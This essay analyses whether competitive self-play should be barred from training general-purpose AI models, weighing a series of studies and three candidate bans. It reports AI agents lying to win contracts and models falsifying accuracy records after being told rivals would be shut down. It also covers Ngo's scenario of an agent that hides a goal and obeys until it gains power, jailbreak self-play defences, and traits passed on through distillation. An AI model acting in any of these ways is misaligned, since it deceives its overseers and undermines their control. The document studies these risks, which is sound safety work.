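The argument for keeping self-play out of general-purpose models is that they might carry competitive habits into their other work. A model that learns to bluff at poker, for example, might later deceive the person it works for.

### How rivalry could shape motives

The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an early version of this argument in *Multi-agent safety* (2020). He describes a group of agents in a simulated world, each rewarded for the food it gathers. To get more food than the others, the agents might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. Competition would produce these skills even though the reward doesn't specify them. Developers would train the agents to get these skills, since the simulated food has no value to them.

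Motives could arise in the same way. If gathering resources helps in almost every contest, an agent may come to pursue resources for their own sake, and Ngo expects the same of building coalitions. A developer could try to penalise bad behaviour during training, but bad behaviour is hard to define in a world whose tasks don't correspond to anything in ours.

The developer would then train the agent briefly on real work. In Ngo's example, an agent that has learned to amass resources now has to run a company without keeping any for itself. It could give up the old goal, or it could keep the goal and work out that the best way to achieve it is to obey until it has more power. Either way, it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while the first requires removing a goal that very long training has reinforced.

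The argument assumes a long period of competition followed by a short period of useful work. Today's language models instead spend the long first stage predicting text, and the published self-play experiments come later and mostly last a few hundred steps. Ngo's reasoning implies that such a short period of competition is unlikely to replace whatever motives the model already has. Competition would be more likely to replace them if developers made it a large part of training.

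Ngo also notes that a complex environment could shape a single agent much as rivals would. If so, keeping opponents out of training would remove only part of the danger.

As a remedy, Ngo suggested putting human instructions into the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying them even when they conflict with the agents' existing motives. One reader replied that an agent might obey only because it wants to survive and knows that disobedience is fatal, a reason that would disappear outside the simulation. Another said that an agent could learn to obey as a way to get resources, which is the same problem as with the chief executive. Ngo accepted the concern but hoped that timing would help, since the instructions could start 20% of the way through training rather than 99%.

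### Whether rivals also learn honesty

In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), Ngo finds it plausible that competing with one another led humans to develop deception, manipulation and a hunger for power. Ngo counts training among rivals as one of the most dangerous ways to build very capable AI, but warns that not all eight claims are necessarily true as stated.

One reader leaned towards optimism, replying that honesty also arose among competing humans. Another answered that honesty evolved because groups do better when their members can make credible promises or penalize lying. This reader argued that a single AI system learning to deal with people is under no such pressure, and that the conditions for cooperation look fragile even among AI systems.

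Much of this disagreement is about what a liar stands to lose. Suppose a seller can earn $2 from a customer every week by being honest, or $5 once by lying, after which the customer never returns. Lying earns more only if the customer would have come fewer than three times. People often deal with each other repeatedly, whereas a training game can end after one exchange. Players have even less reason to be honest in a zero-sum game, because the two sides can't both gain by trusting each other.

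### Agents that rewrote their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. The two bidders each had a private profile of their true abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner from the bidders' public statements alone. GPT-4o also played an auditor, which could see the profiles and counted false claims.

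After a session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. Only the instructions changed, not the models' weights (their trained parameters). The table gives averages over the six models when the original instructions didn't mention deception.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
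| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns that contained a false claim | 48% | 63% |

The agents were already lying in almost nine sessions out of ten before they had learned anything from competing, so the prospect of a contract was enough to make them deceive. Their win rate then rose sixfold, while the number of false claims rose by about a tenth. More lying is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, though the lies may also have become more convincing.

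Ying and colleagues go further and conclude that deception transfers to new situations better than honesty does. They took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Alibaba's Qwen model won all nine after being guided to deceive and six (67%) after being guided to be honest, a gap of only three scenarios.

The guidance to be honest didn't produce honest agents either. After rewriting with this guidance, Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided rewriting, although fewer of their turns contained false claims. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a truthful bidder would do. Lying also carried no penalty, because the client couldn't check claims or refuse to deal with a liar again. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they left out long-term reputation effects.

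### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did change the weights, training two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 1,024 products, the model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose the one they preferred. Training then made the winning pitch more likely. They did the same with campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. A second version of the method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

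The models were instructed to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked their messages about new products, candidates and articles for several kinds of harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after the second version of the training.

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation of a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
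| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons; the exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The individual falsehoods could be small. One trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, and another described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

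The gains in persuasion were small too. The trained models won at most 57.5% of head-to-head comparisons with the untrained ones. But people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

A second experiment makes the link between winning and lying less certain. El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. The models again became more persuasive, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. Populism and misrepresentation rose with both audiences. Some of the damage therefore depended on what the audience liked, not just on the pressure to win.

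This training was also unlike a game against an opponent that keeps improving, because the same model wrote both pitches and the losing one was discarded. Developers do something very similar when they ask raters to choose the better of two responses and train a model on those choices. If the raters can't tell a true claim from an invented one, that training can also reward invention. El and Zou suggest that real users might reduce the problem, because they know things a simulated audience doesn't and can punish fabrications they spot.

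### Models told that they are competing

In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that at first looks more like a true contest. They trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on programming problems. They told each copy in its prompt that only the most accurate of the three would survive and that the others would be permanently shut down. The prompt also included the three current accuracies, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.70, and the names of the files that recorded them. The models could change those files through the code they wrote during training.

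Zhang and colleagues ran the training ten times for each copy. All three copies sometimes inserted code that falsified the records, and the copy with the highest recorded accuracy did so least often. A run counted as risky if this happened even once, although a run could include hundreds of programs.

This experiment updated the model's weights, but it rewarded the model only for solving the programming problems. Competition with the other copies appeared only in the prompt, so the result is evidence of how a model behaves when told it is competing and can't show what a competitive reward would teach it.

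A related test suggests that the training itself discouraged such behaviour. In that test, researchers prompted a single model to leak secret data. When they rewarded it only for correct code, leaking soon fell to a low level, because the model's harmful programs usually failed to solve the problem. Leaking increased when they added a reward for following the prompt.

Models also misbehaved without rivals. When prompts gave background information but didn't suggest what to do, Llama took harmful actions in about 74% of runs across a range of situations. In one case, Qwen3-14B wrote a false score into a results file to help a developer who hoped to get a better job. Across eight models, prompts that appealed to sympathy or loyalty produced harmful actions almost as often as prompts that appealed to the model's own survival, with average scores of 38% and 41%.

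In Absolute Zero, a model learns by writing programming puzzles and solving them. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote worrying reasoning during this training. They call this the "uh-oh moment", and their example is a passage about outsmarting humans. The puzzle writer earns more when the solver fails, so a competitive reward might have encouraged such thoughts. But a few passages from one small model, without a count of similar passages before training, can't establish that self-play was the cause. They also don't show that the model was trying to outsmart anyone.

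### Competition used to make models safer

Competition can also teach a model to resist manipulation. People often get round a model's safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt written to disguise a harmful request or persuade the model to fulfil it. The usual defence is to collect known jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them, but this leaves the model exposed to new ones.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead had one model play both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, gives the attacker a harmful or harmless request to rewrite. The attacker wins if the defender then does something harmful or refuses a harmless request. A separate model judges the result, and the rewards based on its judgment are zero-sum.

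The zero-sum design guarantees that, at equilibrium, the defender gives no harmful responses that the judge can recognise. This assumes that a refusal always scores zero and a harmful response scores less. If some prompt could still draw a harmful response, the attacker would use it and the defender would do better to refuse, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium. Real training only approaches equilibrium.

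The practical gains were still considerable. Jailbreaks from a collection called WildJailbreak worked on Qwen2.5-14B 74% of the time before training. This fell to 51% after training on a fixed set of attacks and to 37% after self-play. The self-play model also did slightly better in a test of general conversation. The two methods were about equal on another collection of jailbreaks, and self-play reduced a Llama model's conversational quality somewhat.

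The attacker, too, learned poorly from a fixed opponent. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, got better results by using separate models for the attacker and defender and making the game non-zero-sum. If the attacker earned the opposite of the defender's reward, it could win by making the defender write gibberish. Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful.

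Paulus and colleagues also ran a version in which the attacker learned only to format its prompts correctly, not to improve its attacks. The table shows how often jailbreaks from three collections worked on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Jailbreak collection | Before training | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame, attacker doesn't improve | AdvGame, attacker improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
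| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Do Anything Now | 36.3% | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

A ban on all competitive training would therefore give up some, but not all, of the safety gain. Even when the attacker didn't improve, AdvGame achieved between 82% and 99% of the reduction in successful attacks. Letting the attacker improve still matters, because on WildJailbreak it halves the number of attacks that succeed. However, AdvGame also reduced the Llama model's compliance with a set of harmless requests that looked suspicious, from 99% to 70%.

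AdvGame trains a defender against a separate model that learns to fool it, so developers can lock the attacker away or use it only for testing. Self-RedTeam trains the same weights for both roles, so the model that will serve the public also practises disguising harmful requests as innocent ones. Paulus and colleagues object to sharing weights because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is, in their view, unsafe to deploy. Self-RedTeam's safety scores still improved, but they measure whether people can talk the model into causing harm. A model could do well on them while becoming more willing to deceive people.

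### Contests that reward deception

The evidence is strongest against contests in which a model wins by persuading a judge who can't check the facts. El and Zou's training made models less truthful on most measures in such a setting, and the bidding agents lied freely in another. In both cases a false claim could win and carried no penalty if it failed. An opponent adds pressure to take false claims further, but a model trained alone to please the same judge would have much the same incentive to make them.

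Poker and other games with hidden information directly reward deceiving the opponent. Better checking can't remove this incentive, because a bluff is a legal move. Nobody has shown that the habit spreads to a model's other work. SPIRAL trained language models on poker and negotiation but tested them mostly on mathematics and science.

Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model for equally long, one on a game that rewards bluffing and the other on a similar game that doesn't. They could then compare how often the copies lie in unrelated work, such as reporting whether their own code passed its tests. To test Ngo's claim that later training only hides a motive, they could briefly train both copies to be honest and see whether the lying returns in settings that appear unmonitored.

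Contests decided by a proof checker are less worrying. A proposer can earn reward by writing a theorem that is hard to prove, but it gains nothing by misleading the solver about whether a proof is valid, because Lean checks that. Self-play on software bugs is a harder case. A program also checks every repair, but the proposer practises damaging code and weakening the tests that would reveal the damage. A saboteur would use the same skills, and the published results measure only how well the model repairs software.

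## Deciding what a restriction would cover

Competitive training is most worrying where a model can win by deceiving someone, and least worrying where a proof checker decides the result. A developer can't just forbid a model to learn deception, because nobody can check in advance what it will learn. A workable rule has to refer to something visible, such as the reward formula or the source of the tasks. Each of the three candidate rules below would apply to any training that changes the weights of a general-purpose model.

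1. Game ban: no training in games that one copy of the model must lose.
2. Rivalry ban: no reward for one copy when another copy fails.
3. Self-play ban: no tasks or opponents that come from copies or earlier versions of the model.

Of the rules, the rivalry ban is the closest to confinement as defined so far. The table shows how each would treat methods from the earlier sections.

| Training method | Game ban | Rivalry ban | Self-play ban |
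|---|---|---|---|
| Poker and negotiation (SPIRAL) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Attacker against defender, zero-sum (Self-RedTeam) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Proposer gains from difficulty (Absolute Zero, R-Zero, SPICE) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Proposer gains from the solver's progress (CompassPlay) | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A different model writes the problems (AlphaProof) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
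| People write the problems | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The self-play ban is broad. It would allow Gemini to write problems for AlphaProof but not for a later version of Gemini. A developer would also break it by having last year's model write exercises for this year's, even if nothing in the training resembles a contest.

The rivalry ban should cover only rewards that one copy of a model can raise by causing another to fail. If it covered every reward that rises when another copy fails, it would outlaw much of the ordinary reinforcement learning that developers use on language models. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and four succeed. Many algorithms subtract the average score, here 0.5, from the score of each attempt, so a success counts as 0.5. If one of the other successful attempts had failed, the average would have been 0.375 and the success would have counted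 as 0.625. Each attempt's adjusted score therefore rises when another fails, but no attempt can affect the others, so the model can't learn to make them fail.

This wording also exempts training in which a rater picks the better of two responses. The exemption is convenient for developers, who use such comparisons widely, but it also allows El and Zou's sales-pitch training, where the problem was that the judge couldn't check the facts. A developer worried about deception would need a separate rule for that kind of training, whichever of the three bans it chose.

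### Hard cases

In Self-play SWE-RL, a coding model acts as both a proposer, which plants bugs in software, and a solver, which tries to repair them. When the solver never fixes a bug, the proposer gets a reward of −0.8 and the solver gets −1. Because both can lose at once, the game isn't zero-sum, and a ban on zero-sum games would allow it, even though the proposer usually gains when the solver fails.

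The rivalry ban would forbid that reward but still allow rewarding the proposer for any valid bug, which worked almost as well. The developer would therefore lose little, but safety might also improve little, because the model would still practise damaging code and weakening the tests that reveal the damage. The self-play ban would stop that practice too, but the developer would lose the method's whole lead over ordinary training. Having a separate model plant the bugs, and never releasing that model, might give up less performance, much as a developer could withhold the attacker in AdvGame. Wei and colleagues didn't test this. They tested only a fixed set of saved bugs, which can't change as the solver improves.

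A coding model that can write and run any program can do a large part of what people do on computers, so it would be hard to accept a developer's claim that it is a narrow system outside the rule.

The theorem prover that Bailey and colleagues trained is a better candidate for exemption. It looks general-purpose by origin because it began as a language model, and its proposer was rewarded more when the solver failed. But it writes Lean proofs and does little else. If exemptions depended on origin, the rivalry ban would rule out this kind of self-play for any prover that started as a language model, with very little gain in safety. It makes more sense to judge the finished system by what it does, provided its weights are never used to build a general-purpose model. Otherwise a developer could copy its general model, train the copy as a "prover" through competitive self-play, and then turn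 the result back into an assistant.

Developers will have a reason to seek exceptions, because general-purpose models now prove theorems themselves. A developer could ask for an exception for any contest that a program judges. That exception would be hard to keep narrow, because it would also cover the bug-planting game, where a program checks the repairs.

Robot soccer is an awkward case for different reasons. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes training S1, a general robot model that learns tasks from demonstrations in its prompt, against recent versions of itself in a simulator. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), S1 first practised dribbling and kicking in drills that used human movements as a reference. In self-play, its only objective was to score. After more than 140 years of simulated play, S1 could dribble past a defender, shield the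 ball, tackle and get up after a fall. The company then moved the trained policy into a real humanoid robot.

The game ban might not cover soccer, which seems an obvious target. If the reward counts goals scored and ignores goals conceded, the game isn't zero-sum. Two copies that let each other score would then both do well. Skild AI's announcement doesn't give the reward formula, and a rule shouldn't depend on such a detail. The rivalry ban avoids this problem because a copy that scores does so at the expense of one that failed to stop it.

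Whether S1 counts as general-purpose is less clear. It outputs joint angles 50 times a second, so it can't lie in words, but a competitive habit might lead it to shove past someone to reach a shelf. Skild AI presents self-play as a way for robots to go beyond the human data they learned from. The company says it is extending the approach to everyday tasks, and asks what much longer runs on a virtual construction site or in a virtual home would produce. Confinement would allow a separate copy of S1 that plays soccer, since that would be a narrow system, but not a competitive training stage that every S1 robot goes through. As Humanoids Daily points out, the company hasn't shown that soccer improves S1 at commercial tasks, so nobody yet knows what it would lose by keeping soccer training separate.

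The rivalry ban does best on these cases, provided that it covers only failures a copy can cause and that it continues to apply to the weights wherever they are used, so that a specialised copy can't be reused as a general model. It would not deal with everything a model might learn from planting bugs.

### Earlier proposals for bounded systems

The idea of getting broad ability from narrow systems is older than today's language models. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that people want AI to perform tasks, and that a collection of specialised services could perform all of them without a single agent pursuing its own goals. Human organisations already work like this. A chemical company employs chemists, engineers and accountants, and gains little by teaching one person everything they know.

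Drexler pictures possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region, like a tile. A request goes to the nearest suitable service. To find it, a system could represent tasks and services as lists of numbers and look for the closest match, as online shops do when they recommend products. If no existing service covers a task, another service develops one that does.

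Drexler expected specialisation to persist and doubted that one system could usefully cover the whole range of human knowledge. The leading language models now cover much more of that range than his forecast suggests, which weakens it, though developers can still choose to build specialised systems. Bounded services can also draw on broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, a limited task that benefits from wide knowledge of the world.

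Drexler didn't want to rule out open-ended training either, and thought it might be necessary for general learning ability. If it produced systems nobody could trust, developers could go back to an earlier, harmless version and have several different systems compete to build the smallest program that can still learn a wide range of test tasks. Making the program that small would remove knowledge of the world, along with any basis for dangerous plans. The proposal is still a sketch, and it would suit current models badly because much of their usefulness comes from their knowledge of the world.

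In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) evaluates plans on competitiveness as well as safety. A plan is training competitive if a developer with a reasonable lead could carry out the training without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. A plan that fails either test might go unused, even if it would produce a safe system.

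STEM AI, the proposal most like confinement, is a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Without a detailed model of human behaviour, it should be much less able to trick people. Researchers would also inspect its internal workings to make sure it considers nothing outside its field. Hubinger thinks such a system could be very valuable, for instance in curing diseases, but sees its limited range of uses as one of its biggest weaknesses. It also couldn't help make other AI systems safe, because that requires thinking about people. And it might still build other models that consider things outside its field.

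AlphaZero meets Hubinger's condition, but a Lean prover that starts from a language model doesn't, because the language model was trained on a great deal of text about people. Confinement as described here is looser than STEM AI, because it restricts how developers train a general model but not which subjects the model covers.

Richard Ngo has proposed something close to the reverse of confinement. Ngo ranks four kinds of training, from the safest but hardest route to general intelligence to the easiest but most dangerous:

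1. training a language model to answer questions correctly;
2. reinforcement learning on limited tasks, such as games;
3. reinforcement learning on general tasks, in large simulations and over long periods;
4. reinforcement learning in competition with other agents.

A developer would start the agent with competition, where progress is fastest, and move it to a safer kind of training each time it reached a certain level. In the final stage, the agent would only answer questions.

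The plan depends on two hypotheses. One is that safer training is hard mainly at the start, so an agent that is already capable would learn almost as fast in it as in competitive training. Ngo's reasons are that people can make language tasks as hard as they like, that a capable agent needs less help finding what earns reward, and that experience of a world gives words something to refer to. The other is that the agent doesn't keep dangerous habits from the competitive stage. Ngo was very unsure of this and suggested removing the parts of the network responsible for pursuing goals before each move to safer training, if researchers could find them.

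The history of language models counts against the first hypothesis. Developers started with text, made fast progress and added reinforcement learning later, the opposite order, as Ngo noticed at the time. The second hypothesis conflicts with Ngo's own example of the apparently good chief executive, whose old motive survives later training by staying hidden. One reader doubted that question-answering is safe, since a system that can write a good advertising slogan must understand human psychology and how to pursue profit. Another thought all four kinds of training were so dangerous that the differences hardly mattered. Ngo replied that a system could plausibly be far more intelligent than people and much less inclined to pursue goals.

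### How a general model could use narrow ones

Under confinement, a general-purpose model could still benefit from self-play that happened elsewhere. The simplest way is to call the narrow system as a tool. The general model states a theorem, the prover searches for a proof, and Lean checks it. The general model's weights don't change, and a developer can log every call. Drexler also argues that when a system is trained with access to an efficient tool, there is little pressure for it to develop the same ability internally, which makes the ability easier to monitor. But the general model has to recognise when the tool applies and translate its problem into the tool's language, which is easy for a proof or a chess position but not for most business decisions.

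A developer could instead train the general model on the narrow system's outputs, such as proofs or annotated games, which AI researchers call distillation. The general model then has some of the skill itself and may be able to apply it to problems that no tool would fit. But distillation doesn't always work as well as self-play. In the SPIRAL experiments, training a small model on a stronger model's games improved it about half as much as self-play did.

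The third way is through people. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for patterns of activity that corresponded to chess concepts. They kept the concepts that another program could learn from examples and that were unusual in human games. They then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and afterwards the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. A person could write such a concept down, and a general-purpose model could learn it from the text.

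This approach resembles another plan on Hubinger's list, microscope AI, in which people study what a model has learned and use the knowledge themselves instead of letting the model act. The approach is slow, and four chess players are a small sample, but a person has understood everything that reaches the general model.

### Whether unwanted traits could pass too

Distillation may carry over more than the skill. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with, say, cats, and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat, though its training data never mentioned cats.

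Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights, θ₀. Suppose that the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and Δ is

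Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so whatever the input is about, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait and usually moves it a little closer. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the trait will show up in behaviour, and it doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, for which Δ has no particular meaning.

The risky case for confinement is a specialised copy of the general model. A developer might copy its model, train the copy by competitive self-play, and then use the copy's proofs to train the original. The copy and the original would share their starting weights, whereas AlphaZero, at the other extreme, started from random weights.

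Later experiments mostly support this ordering, but they don't show that different starting weights make a student safe. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no clear transfer of three animal preferences between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran many more trials with small models. They looked for students that named the teacher's animal more readily than every comparison student taught by an unbiased teacher.

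| What teacher and student had in common | Runs that beat every comparison | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models was usually tiny, though in one run with different starting weights and data order the rise was 61 points. Tang and colleagues also found the effect without LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts a small add-on to the network, so LoRA alone can't explain it.

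Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested a more serious trait than a liking for cats, with training data closer to what a developer would use under confinement than lists of numbers. They made two teacher models from Qwen3-32B, one readier than the other to accept a risk of harming people in pursuit of a goal. Both teachers answered the same science questions, and the researchers trained smaller student models with different starting weights on only the correct answers. In test scenarios, students built on IBM's Granite model chose the safer option 52% of the time if they had learned from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28% if they had learned from the harm-accepting one. The teachers had scored 56% and 25%, so most of the difference had passed through correct answers to science questions. The effect was weaker with teachers built on a Mistral model, whose Granite students hardly differed.

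Habits of action can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) gave a teacher model a preference for deleting things, then trained students on its plans for harmless tasks after discarding every plan that mentioned deletion. When a student with the same base model as the teacher could carry out its actions, it irreversibly destroyed something in 34% of its sessions. The untrained model did so in 6%, and a student whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions did so in 11%. In a simpler test, the habit also seemed to pass from Llama to Qwen, but one of the three Qwen students became less destructive.

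Filtering doesn't stop the transfer. Dang and colleagues had another model audit the remaining plans. It removed one in 1,200, and the transfer didn't fall. Tang and Yen found that the effect persisted when a different model rewrote the answers. Leaving out the roughly 2% of tokens on which the two teachers would have differed narrowed the gap between students but didn't close it.

A developer could avoid the teacher's text by letting the student write its own answers and having the teacher only score each token. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that this passed on more misaligned behaviour than ordinary training on the teacher's answers, at least between models with the same starting weights. They also found that the behaviour was easy to reverse, since good examples from almost any subject, or a well-behaved teacher,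 restored the student. Tang and Yen had less success with further safety training, which made their students more careful, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still lagged behind.

The researchers planted the trait on purpose in these experiments, so the results show that a trait can pass from a specialist to a general model, but not whether self-play would give the specialist a trait worth worrying about. It's hard to see what AlphaZero could pass on through chess moves beyond a style of chess. A prover that began as a language model could have habits that matter elsewhere, but a Lean proof probably leaves less room for them than a page of reasoning in English.

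A rivalry ban that applies only to the weights would miss this channel. To cover it, the ban could also require developers to use competitively trained copies of a general model only as tools, not as teachers, unless a test shows that teaching is safe. To test this, a developer could train one student on proofs the prover wrote before self-play and another on proofs of the same theorems it wrote afterwards, then compare how often each student lies or takes risks in unrelated work. Any consistent difference would be due to what self-play had added. The developer would need to repeat the test with several students of each kind, because results can vary widely between training runs. Three of Dang and colleagues' students, trained in the same way, chose a destructive action first in 9%, 38% and 60% of trials.

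## Estimating how much capability a developer would give up

Each of the three candidate rules forbids everything the previous one does, so the capability loss can only grow from the game ban to the rivalry ban to the self-play ban. No published study appears to measure this loss for a leading model, so any estimate has to combine results from small models with assumptions, and it depends heavily on those assumptions.

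### Speed and ceiling

A restriction on training can mean that a model needs k times as much computation to reach the same ability. A developer can make up for this by buying more computers or waiting for better algorithms. The restriction can also limit the ability a model can reach, so that some problems stay unsolved however long it trains with the permitted methods.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, distinguish a lower ceiling from slower progress toward it, using the curve that Bailey and colleagues fitted to theorem proving. In this curve, A is the ceiling, and C_mid and B determine how quickly the model approaches it. Khatri and colleagues found that training methods differ in their ceilings, but that several adjustments researchers had credited with raising the ceiling, including changes to the curriculum, mostly changed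 how quickly the model approached it. This gives a weak reason to expect that giving up a self-generated curriculum would mainly slow the model's progress. The reason is weak because a proposer can add new problems as well as rearrange old ones.

In a short experiment, a lower ceiling can look like slightly slower learning. Suppose a model starts at zero, B is 1, and both methods reach half their ceilings after one unit of computation. The ceiling, A, is 70% for unrestricted training and 65% for restricted training. Reaching a score of R then takes R/(A − R) units.

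| Target score | Unrestricted | Restricted | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| 64% | 10.7 | 64 | 6 |
| 66% | 16.5 | never | no limit |

A researcher who stopped at 50% would report that the restriction requires a third more computation. A value of k therefore holds only for the target at which it was measured and is a poor guide to harder ones.

Performance ceilings can be raised, though. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes work by Khatri and colleagues in which a larger model matched and then passed an 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. Letting a model write longer answers also raised the ceiling, but performance improved more slowly at first. A restricted developer could use such changes to recover some lost ability, but an unrestricted rival could make them too, so the gap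 between them might remain.

If later training mostly draws out abilities that pretraining created, as OpenAI argues, the three rules should lower the capability ceiling only slightly, because none of them stops a developer from pretraining on human text. But later training can draw out a lot. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply to OpenAI, says that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Without the later training, a developer would have had a weaker product, even if pretraining had already created the ability. The figures don't show which kinds of later training produced the gain.

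### Work that a program can check

Most of the measurements come from mathematics and programming. They suggest that developers can drop the competitive reward and lose almost no capability. In the bug-planting experiment by Wei and colleagues, for example, a reward for any valid bug worked nearly as well as the competitive one.

*CompassPlay* tested a progress-based reward. In theorem proving, it reached the same total of proved theorems as a difficulty-based reward with 40% fewer GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor). In programming, with a 7-billion-parameter model, it beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 percentage points, and by 2.7 points on mathematics problems that the training hadn't targeted. These results support a k of about 1 for the rivalry ban in these subjects, provided that the developer has a good set of target problems. The theorem-proving result alone would give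 a k of 0.6, but k can't be below 1 because an unrestricted developer can use the better reward too.

In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, explains why rewarding difficulty alone might not work. If one model earns reward by asking another hard mathematics questions, it could ask for the product of two 30-digit numbers. That is difficult for a language model, and a computer can check the answer, but practising it doesn't improve the model in a way people care about, so someone still has to decide what the questions should teach.

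A developer would give up more capability under the self-play ban here, because it also removes the cooperative proposer. The theorem-proving run by Bailey and colleagues allows a rough estimate. Self-play took about 2.5 million proof attempts to pass a ceiling that ordinary training hadn't reached after 4 million, so k was more than 1.6 for a target near that ceiling and has no limit above it. This estimate comes from one small prover, and the comparison was with training on a fixed set of statements. The ban would still let a different model write new problems and a scheduling program choose among them, as AlphaProof's developers did, so the true loss could be smaller.

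### Skills that depend on an opponent

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told Patel that self-play had interested him as a way to create models from computation, without data. But he had come to think that the older kind, in which agents compete, was "too narrow", though good for negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills. Sutskever had long been enthusiastic about the method, but he offered no measurements to support this judgement. SPIRAL's small models improved at mathematics by playing poker, which counts somewhat against his view. Still, if he is roughly right, banning competitive self-play would reduce capability only slightly in most work and much more in a few fields.

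Cyber defence is probably the hardest of these to give up, because a defender has to withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet. In the jailbreak experiments by Paulus and colleagues, letting the attacker improve halved the number of successful attacks on one collection. Under the rivalry ban, a developer could recover some of this capability by training its model against an attacker built from a different model, since the ban covers only copies of the same model. But the training would still be a contest, so much of the risk might remain.

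Trading has a similar difficulty. Past prices show how traders behaved, but not how they would have responded to orders that nobody placed. Copies of a model can respond to such orders, though perhaps not as human traders would. Confining self-play to narrow systems would give up less capability here, because a general-purpose model could query a narrow trading system trained through competitive self-play. A narrow system is a less natural substitute in cyber defence, which draws on general skill in reading and writing software.

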